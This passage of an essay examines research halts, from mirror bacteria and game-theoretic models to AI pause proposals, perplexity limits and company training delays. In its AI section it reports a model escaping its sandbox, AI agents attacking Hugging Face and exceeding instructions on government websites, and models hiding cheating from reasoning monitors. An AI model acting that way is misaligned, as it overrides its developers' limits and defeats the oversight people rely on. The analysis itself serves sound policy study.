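In May 2026 the Barcelona group concluded in a modelling paper that mirror life was "highly unlikely" to become widespread, the kind of reassurance that might loosen a halt. Within two weeks someone was quoting that conclusion in an online argument. The group later dropped the sentence from the abstract, and Agashe and colleagues published a reply.

No funder or government seems to have relaxed anything in the meantime. On 31 July, two months after the paper appeared, Kalra and colleagues were still urging the United States to prevent mirror life "by anyone, anywhere". At most, the early reassurance influenced the debate. It might matter more in ten years, if a laboratory close to success could cite such a paper before its critics had replied.

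Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why one reassuring study can seldom justify a very low estimate. When an argument puts the chance of disaster at almost nothing, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Suppose a study puts p at 0.001%, under the invented threshold of 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the study has a serious flaw, in which case p is still 10%. The overall probability is then about 0.5%, fifty times the threshold. The chance of a serious flaw would have to be less than one in a thousand for the overall probability to fall below the threshold. Few single papers in any field are that reliable, so the halt should hold until other groups, using other methods, have looked for a serious flaw and failed to find one.

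Alarming studies also need checking, and their results also spread early. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience released its antibiotic simulations in November 2025, and Ireland reported the result the following February, months before the September paper. But acting too soon on a false alarm delays something nobody can yet make, while acting too soon on false reassurance could do far more harm. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more checking before loosening a halt than before keeping one. That doesn't justify delaying useful work on mirror molecules, where a delay does real harm.

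The people best able to check these studies also have something at stake. Reacting to the 2024 warning, Víctor de Lorenzo, a biotechnologist at Spain's National Center of Biotechnology, described a "firefighter-pyromaniac paradox" in which a scientist lights a fire, warns everyone about it and then offers to lead the effort to put it out, drawing attention to the field. His example was Jon Beckwith, who in 1969 announced the first isolation of a gene and warned of the dangers of genetic manipulation at the same press conference. De Lorenzo also objected that nearly all the scientists behind the warning were American or worked within the American sphere of influence.

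The paradox applies more to some of the people who warned of the risk than to others. Esvelt and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund get grants and attention because of the risk, whereas Kate Adamala gave up her own research goal.

Sceptics have interests as well. Ting Zhu's laboratory makes mirror-image molecules and could lose from a broad moratorium. De Lorenzo has spent years developing engineered bacteria to clean up pollution, but the public rejects them, and he worries that talk of danger will provoke another backlash. He later co-wrote *Ecological constraints to mirror life*. These interests don't make the models wrong, just as Damon Binder's job at Coefficient Giving doesn't make the reply to them wrong.

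So the two camps' incentives are not completely opposed, but there is enough rivalry between them to make a joint test useful. If Zhu and Esvelt agreed beforehand on an immune test, and on what each would concede if it went against him, the result would persuade more people than another study by either camp.

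## When will other scientists keep to a halt?

A joint test might narrow the disagreement between Zhu and Esvelt, but scientists in laboratories that took no part also have to keep to a halt. They will ask what they could gain by going ahead, and whether somebody else will do it anyway. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people choose, has two simple models of their situation.

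### Two games

Suppose two laboratories can each build something dangerous or abstain. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for a laboratory.

| What happens | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 4 | 4 |
| It builds alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| It abstains alone | 1 | 1 |

In the assurance game, a laboratory that expects the other to abstain should abstain too, because 4 is more than 3. If it expects the other to build, it should build, because 2 is more than 1. So each laboratory will abstain if it is confident enough that the other will, which with these payoffs means thinking the chance is above 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses the game's other name, the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

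The prisoner's dilemma differs in only one number, but that makes building better whatever the other laboratory does. Both build and get 2, though each would have got 4 if both had halted. Promises don't help, because a laboratory that believes the other's promise still gains by breaking its own.

A danger that would also kill its maker looks more like the assurance game, because anyone who builds alone suffers the catastrophe as well as winning the prize. Halting may be even easier than in that game. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses the choice of whether to go ahead with AI systems that build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, but the model is general. Each player who goes ahead gains 1 and causes each player an expected harm of r. If r is below 1/2, both players are better off when both go ahead. If r is between 1/2 and 1, they are in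 a prisoner's dilemma. If r is above 1, going ahead harms a player more than it benefits them, so they should abstain even if the other doesn't.

If the 2024 warning is right, mirror bacteria belong in that last range, because the gain from making them is so small. A biologist who believed the warning would keep to the halt without any assurance that others would too.

This assumes that the harms from different builders add up. If one builder would doom everybody, a second adds no danger. Conitzer compares this to neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other might as well enjoy some too. When r is above 1, this produces an assurance game, in which both neighbours might light candles simply because they always have. A second mirror bacterium would bring its maker little benefit, so the temptation to build one is weak.

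*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone when the winner takes nearly everything. Each player expects the same loss from the catastrophe whether it builds or waits, so the loss does not affect its choice, and rational players race even when they expect to lose by it. But this holds only for a player who thinks the other will build regardless. If waiting might prevent the catastrophe, the full loss counts against building. A huge prize makes people expect others to build, so the argument is stronger for advanced AI, the paper's subject, than for mirror bacteria, which offer a smaller prize.

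### When people disagree about the danger

Scientists act on their own estimates of the danger. Suppose building alone would be worth 9 to a laboratory if it were perfectly safe. A laboratory that thinks the danger reduces this by 6 is left with 3, which puts it in the assurance game. One that thinks the danger reduces it by only 4 is left with 5, so it builds whatever the other does. The cautious laboratory can work this out. Its choice is then between 2 for building and 1 for halting, so it builds too, even though its estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

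If two laboratories have agreed to halt, one that doubts the danger can therefore undo the halt, provided the cautious one would rather build second than abstain alone. Governments that feared each other's hydrogen bombs had that preference. A biologist who thinks mirror bacteria are lethal has no such reason to make them after someone else has, so a doubter would be less likely to set off a race but could still do the damage alone.

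The doubter might be a drug company. John Glass told Zadeh that "perfect biocontainment is a myth," but that he could see a future drug company promising to build mirror life safely and keep it contained.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest, and if neither does, both race. In between, they may face an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the country behind sees a chance to overtake and races. The model does not make a pause look easy, since much depends on the less worried side, although two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence.

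Neither game covers someone who wants the catastrophe. The two scientists writing in Think Global Health found it hard to imagine anyone choosing mirror bacteria as a weapon, because the harm would be so indiscriminate, but they did not rule out an extremist group that wanted to do as much damage as possible. Assurances would not stop such a group. It would fail only if it found the work too difficult or could not get the materials.

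### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can also break a halt. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when several groups all want what is best for everyone and each can act alone. Each group has to estimate what is best, and some will be too optimistic, so the group that most underestimates the danger decides for all of them.

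A harmful project can go ahead even when the average opinion of it is sound, because it takes only one group to proceed. Suppose each of 10 independent groups has a 5% chance of misjudging such a project as safe and going ahead. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. With 50 groups, that chance rises to about 92%. In general, if N groups each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

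In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, whose descendants became the country's most hated pest.

The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently, and scientists in one field often don't. Everyone at the National Science Foundation's synthetic cell workshop liked the idea of a mirror cell, because they all had the same gap in their knowledge. If errors are completely shared, the chance that at least one of fifty groups goes wrong is no higher than the chance for a single group. But when one group is wrong they all are, so asking a colleague for a second opinion won't catch the mistake.

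Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. One is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning, though they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes they are afraid to release the evidence itself.

They can also allow for the curse in their own estimates. Sensible bidders at an auction bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. Similarly, a scientist about to go ahead should ask what it would mean if everyone else had decided not to. In one version of the model, where a typical error is 1, two groups should each act only if they estimate the project's value at more than 0.54, and four groups only if they estimate it at more than 1. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* shows that fully rational people would never all follow their first impressions. With 15 people who are each right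 75% of the time, someone with a favourable impression should act on it only about 15% of the time. They would still make many mistakes, and the post finds that a majority vote reduces them much faster.

The last remedy is for scientists to defer to the group by following a law, a custom, a vote or their honest guess at how a vote would go. They can still think the group is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought".

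If only those able to carry out a project can vote on it, the vote leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. For example, a future vote among laboratories able to make mirror bacteria would exclude Kate Adamala because she stopped her research.

Deferring to the group can also suppress sound dissent. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a good deal of progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries wanted them to stop. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably thought that was wrong. But they add that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that people already conform too much, and that anyone who wants a project stopped should show what harm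 it would do.

That demand is fair, and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria tried to meet it. Their case also began with a maverick, Kevin Esvelt. If he had deferred to the synthetic biologists who liked mirror cells, he might have kept his worry to himself. But he dissented by making an argument that others could check, not by building anything. A commenter on the post recommends this division between thought and action, writing, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." The advice is harder to apply when speaking is the dangerous act, as it was for Ellsberg and for the physicists deciding whether to publish on fission.

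Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks institutions usually deal with the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch side effects. The curse matters most where no later check would catch a mistake, which Armstrong expects with rare extreme disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. All three conditions apply to mirror bacteria.

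### What makes a halt credible

The number of capable groups matters in the games as well as in the curse. If ten laboratories play the same assurance game and any one of them can spoil the outcome for the rest, abstaining is worthwhile for each only if there is a better than even chance that the other nine will all abstain. Each of the others must therefore be about 93% likely to abstain. With fifty laboratories, the figure is nearly 99%.

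High cost limits how many scientists can pursue a line of research. Henry Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, told DeMarco for *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* that expensive research without a huge commercial payoff is easier to slow or stop, though he knows of no guaranteed way to do so.

Expensive work also needs a funder, so a few agencies can decide whether it goes ahead, instead of many separate laboratories. But George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Harvard Magazine for *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that limits on recombinant DNA and on federal money for new embryonic stem cell lines backfired, because investors paid start-ups to continue the work. He said a moratorium is "something that only the good guys are going to sign up for". His objection is strong where there are treatments to sell, but investors have much less reason to fund a project with no obvious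 product.

Scientists are therefore more likely to keep to a halt if they lose little by it. Chemists don't need mirror cells to make mirror molecules, so the main motive left for making the cells is the challenge, as Jack Szostak told Harvard Magazine. Glory goes mostly to whoever is first, so it could tempt a scientist even when money doesn't. But glory depends on recognition from other scientists, so there would be less of it if journals refused to publish work on creating mirror life, as DeMarco suggests they could.

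Laboratories also need to see what others are doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms facing a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, only racing is stable, and when it is high, the firms restrain themselves. At intermediate risk, either can happen, and this range is wider the more a rival's progress hurts a firm. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint at intermediate risk may survive only when the delay is short, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead. At high risk, restraint can survive any delay. Visibility therefore matters most for dangers that people take seriously but are not sure about.

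Church would rely on tracking purchases. About twenty years ago, he proposed monitoring the materials needed for dangerous biology, which led to an international group of DNA manufacturers that screens orders. He now wants a record of all custom-made DNA that laboratories buy, kept in an encrypted database that investigators could search if a new threat appeared.

Experimental evidence suggests that a clear line helps people cooperate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play for money in groups of ten. Each student lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. Eight of ten groups managed it. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the number of chips they needed could be anything from 100 to 200, the groups gave 77 on average, and nine of ten had no chance of avoiding the loss. According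 to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, other experiments have found the same, though an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold.

Doubt about how bad mirror bacteria would be may therefore weaken a halt less than doubt about which step towards them is too far. But the students all knew that some loss was coming, so the experiment is weak evidence of how scientists would act if they thought there might be no danger.

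Finally, a halt is more believable when its leaders give up something of their own. Adamala's decision showed other biologists that someone who badly wanted a mirror cell had found the warning convincing. One laboratory's restraint does less to reduce the danger directly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates, in a model of competing AI companies, that if one company almost stops its research and its rivals adjust, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

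The table applies these conditions to the halts that scientists proposed themselves. Some of the entries are close calls.

| Case | Few groups | High cost | Funders in control | Visible work | Little lost | Clear line | Leaders gave up own work | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Only at the organism | Yes | Untested |
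| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Briefly | No |
| Fission secrecy in the US, 1940 | Partly | No | No, but editors were | Yes | Yes, authors kept the credit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but they wanted it | Tests only | No | Partly | Some, for a time | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, for a short pause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
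| Bird flu, 2012 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edited babies, 2015 | No | No | No | Only to insiders | Disputed | Yes | No | No |

No single condition was enough to make scientists keep to a halt. The hydrogen bomb was very expensive and only two countries were close to building one, but the American government controlled the money and wanted the weapon. The pause on gene-edited babies had one of the clearest lines, at pregnancy, but He Jiankui was able to cross it because the work was cheap and the colleagues who knew about it kept quiet.

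All three halts that held had a clear line and leaders who stopped their own work, and none required scientists to give up much for long. A halt on mirror bacteria would also involve relatively little sacrifice and lost benefit, but it would have to last for decades, whereas the two biological pauses that held were over within about a year.

### What distance in time does

Suppose, with invented numbers, that being first to make a mirror cell would be worth 100 to a laboratory. If the laboratory has a 2% chance of ever getting there first, it gives up an expected value of about 2 by promising not to try. If it is a year from success, with an 80% chance, it gives up 80. It is therefore easier for laboratories to agree to stop while the goal is distant, but for the same reason, others can infer little from an early signature about what the signer would do later.

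The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment made pledges that cost them nothing. When the threshold was uncertain, they pledged an average of about 16 chips each and gave about 8. But when they knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. People can make such pledges honestly, and they tend to keep them if doing so still suits them when the time comes.

By the time mirror bacteria can be made, the decision may fall to other people. Many of today's signatories will have retired, and a new director can change a foundation's policy. Scientists can also change their own minds. Hans Bethe's opposition to the hydrogen bomb lasted less than two years, ending after war had broken out and a design looked workable.

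An early halt can still affect who is able to make mirror cells later. If students don't train to make them and funders don't pay for the equipment, fewer groups will be able to break the halt when keeping it means giving up more. Stopping early also gives scientists time to agree on which experiments to rule out and set up ways to monitor compliance.

Scientists disagree about how soon mirror organisms could be made. The usual estimate is 10 to 30 years, but in 2025 Church said "less than a year" and thought that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. That year has passed without a mirror bacterium, but this doesn't refute him, since there is no sign that anyone has tried to make one.

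Scientists could make their restraint more convincing now by giving up something they can nearly do. If a laboratory could make a mirror ribosome and decides not to, it gives up papers, grants and perhaps a drug. That decision is better evidence of how the laboratory will behave in fifteen years than a promise not to make mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet.

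## What have AI researchers tried to rule out in advance?

AI researchers have made promises about things nobody can build yet, and in 2026 two companies also held back work they could already do. But most of the researchers' appeals asked somebody else to act. Some of these promises and appeals are foreclosures. Others are delays, which postpone work, or conditional limits, which let developers continue only after meeting a requirement, such as showing that they can monitor a system.

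### Conscious machines

In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made one of the clearest proposals to rule out a line of AI research in advance. *Artificial Suffering* called for a worldwide moratorium, until 2050, on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. Metzinger feared that people might copy a program in enormous numbers before anyone realised it could suffer. Research into what consciousness is would continue, and its results could end the moratorium early, narrow it or extend it past 2050.

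Metzinger also set out four conditions that he thought a system must meet to suffer. Roughly, it must be conscious, have a model of itself, have states that feel bad, and be unable to experience those states as mere representations. Engineers who could reliably leave out any one of these would avoid the danger. But scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so they could not tell whether a laboratory had broken the moratorium. The word "knowingly" is also a problem, because a company that never investigates can say that it did not know of any risk, so the rule would most restrict the researchers who take the problem seriously.

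No government adopted the moratorium. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with the main scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the theories' criteria. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began a research programme on whether the welfare of its own models might matter. Metzinger wanted this question answered first, but Anthropic is studying it while continuing to build larger models.

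### Readable reasoning

Another narrow appeal tried to preserve developers' ability to check a model's reasoning. Many AI models produce written reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can check it for signs of cheating or sabotage. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers could easily lose this ability. Penalising a model for what it wrote might produce one that still cheated but no longer wrote about it. Developers might also switch to designs that reason in long strings of numbers, which nobody can read.

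The group asked developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding how to train and release models. It did not ask anyone to promise never to build a model with unreadable reasoning. The request is therefore a conditional limit, and a weak one, because each developer decides how much readability is enough.

Developers have partly done what the group asked. OpenAI published a set of monitoring tests in December 2025. But in its April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let automated graders see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning. This is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The same error had affected two earlier models. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it, but outsiders can't inspect a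 company's training runs, so they learn of such errors only if the company notices and discloses them.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

In the best-known broad appeal, an open letter from March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk.

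No leading laboratory paused in response, and no government intervened. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter gave no way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, so a laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to decide for itself where to stop. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter's proposals were far too weak.

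The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed, including Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but not the heads of the leading AI companies. The conditions for lifting the ban are about as vague as the genome-editing summit's "societal consensus", and Alta Charo's complaint about that phrase applies here too. Only governments could enforce such a ban, and none has adopted it.

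A month earlier, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the United Nations General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 but left the governments to choose them. The organisers suggested examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and preventing systems that copy themselves without permission. Leaving the limits open made it easier for people with different fears to sign the same text, but it also postponed the hardest task, which was choosing the limits. With less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had announced no such agreement.

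The most detailed proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar say the prison terms are similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

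The sponsors' summary of the bill defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That is a much lower threshold than far exceeding people at nearly everything. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in July that the leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that could surpass the best people on almost every measure. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. If so, the bill would partly ban current products, and their makers and users would have a good deal to lose.

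The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", even if it is worse than people at other tasks. This criterion is closer to what people actually fear. But it would be hard to prove that a system could do this without letting it try, so the new department would have to rely on indirect tests.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed Sanders's bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. *Newsweek* reported that Sanders urged a ban again in a Senate speech in early December. *Reason* reported that by then Casar had called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

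A ban on recursive self-improvement would restrict a way of building AI rather than a level of ability, so nobody would have to define superintelligence. But it would also be hard to decide which uses of AI to ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that his company and others have for years used AI to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, he imagines AI building its own successors without any human intervention or understanding. Banning only that extreme would be a foreclosure, since AI cannot yet do it, but a ban that also covered the lesser uses would stop work that goes on every day.

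### Companies that slowed themselves down

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask for a slowdown itself. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and now has 1,171. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan.

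The signatories said that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

Two companies did act alone that year, but only briefly. OpenAI halted development of its models in July, after it came out that one of its systems had attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training again in September, while it reviewed cases in which its agents had gone beyond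 their instructions on federal government websites.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This is formally a conditional limit, but the company set the condition and would also decide when it had met it. The pauses were responses to accidents, so they came after the systems existed.

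Anthropic delayed training its next model without an incident prompting it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

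Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. This would slow recursive self-improvement without anyone having to say which uses of AI in research are acceptable.

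Both steps are delays, and Amodei does not want more than that for now. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he says, it would stop.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, explained why staying in the race could be rational. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds the most powerful AI, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By its own estimate, dropping out would make a good outcome less likely. The arithmetic is right, but every company may believe that it is the careful one, in which case none of them would stop.

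### What six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled the effects of Anthropic's two steps. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic is delaying one training run, not its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods in the meantime, so training of the next model may start late, but those methods may make up most of the lost time.

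The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model, even though it is shorter. If Anthropic kept it in place while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The effect is larger because the wait delays the use of each new AI model to build the next, the process that speeds up everything else. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. For that estimate, the group generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

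These numbers are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a group that wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. But the group had no obvious reason to make the 14-day wait look more useful than the six-week delay, so the comparison between the two is probably more reliable than either number.

Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is talking about how much Anthropic loses from the delay, while Lifland is estimating how much time everyone else gains. Both can be right, in which case Anthropic gave up a lot to gain everyone else very little time. The delay might still be useful as a signal to rivals, who have more reason to believe in a company's restraint when it gives up its lead.

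That depends on whether the delay is real. Another LessWrong commenter asked if Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that after such a public statement, an employee would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also begun giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides up its computing power. The computing figures could help outsiders check a delay, since a company that had really put off a large training run would be using the computers for something else or leaving them idle.

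Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, objects to the strategy behind these steps. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which good practices at Anthropic spread as other companies compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, and that this encourages others to race too. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate.

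### Limits measured by perplexity

On the day Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit that all the leading laboratories would share. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. The proposal is a conditional limit rather than a foreclosure. Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each threshold once they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. In the same post, *People must remain in control of the future*, the company calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

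OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to tell when a model reaches a threshold. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2. (In practice the units are often pieces of words. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the model's loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct unit.) Since a lower perplexity means better prediction, laboratories might agree not to train a model with a perplexity below some number on an agreed text until they could monitor such a model reliably.

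Pachocki had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer view of where the company stood. A commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than counting computing power. Much of the recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on the amount used would miss.

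A shared number would fill one of the gaps in the 2023 letter, which gave laboratories no way to tell whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work on shared measures. But the number would have to measure the right thing, and he saw drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, though he called it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

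Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A laboratory could therefore stay at the agreed perplexity and keep making its models more capable through more reinforcement learning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had warned that heavier reinforcement learning might make models' written reasoning harder to follow, so a limit on perplexity alone could undermine the earlier appeal about readable reasoning and make models harder to monitor.

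Kaplan's reply supports combining perplexity with other measures rather than dropping it. By his account, Pachocki had already suggested limits based on loss "and other measurements". They agree on more than they dispute. Both accept that laboratories should have to earn the right to go further, and both have published figures they used to keep private.

Lifland is more sceptical of conditional limits in general. He expects endless arguments over whether a given model is safe enough, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is easier to check, but the METR commenter's point suggests that companies could still find ways to do more research with the computing power they were allowed.

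### Who could enforce these limits?

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI had taken a similar position years earlier in *Governance of superintelligence*. It wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a process for this.

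| Proposal | Kind | Who could enforce it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's ban on conscious AI, 2021 | Foreclosure until 2050, open to revision | Governments and funders | No government adopted it |
| Six-month pause, March 2023 | Delay | Laboratories, or governments if they refused | No leading laboratory paused |
| Readable reasoning, July 2025 | Conditional limit | Each developer | Partly followed, with an accidental lapse |
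| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Foreclosure, with the lines still to be chosen | Governments, by agreement | No agreement announced |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Foreclosure with conditions for lifting it | Governments | No ban |
| AI company staff, July 2026 | Tools for a later delay | The US government, with others | Request only |
| OpenAI's training pauses, July and September 2026 | Conditional limit | OpenAI | Carried out |
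| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Foreclosure, plus a pause until rules exist | A new federal department | Not passed |
| Casar's ban on recursive self-improvement | Foreclosure | The US government, if Congress passes it | A priority for the next Congress |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Delay | Anthropic | Under way |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Repeated delay | Anthropic | Experimental |
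| OpenAI's shared capability limits, November 2026 | Conditional limit | Not stated | Kaplan offered to work on measures |

The restraints that have taken effect are mild ones that a company can impose on itself and end whenever it likes. The proposals to rule out research in advance all need governments, and the American government has so far refused. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

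A few days later Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord may make companies easier to inspect, since Amodei says it favours outside evaluators like those Anthropic has let in.

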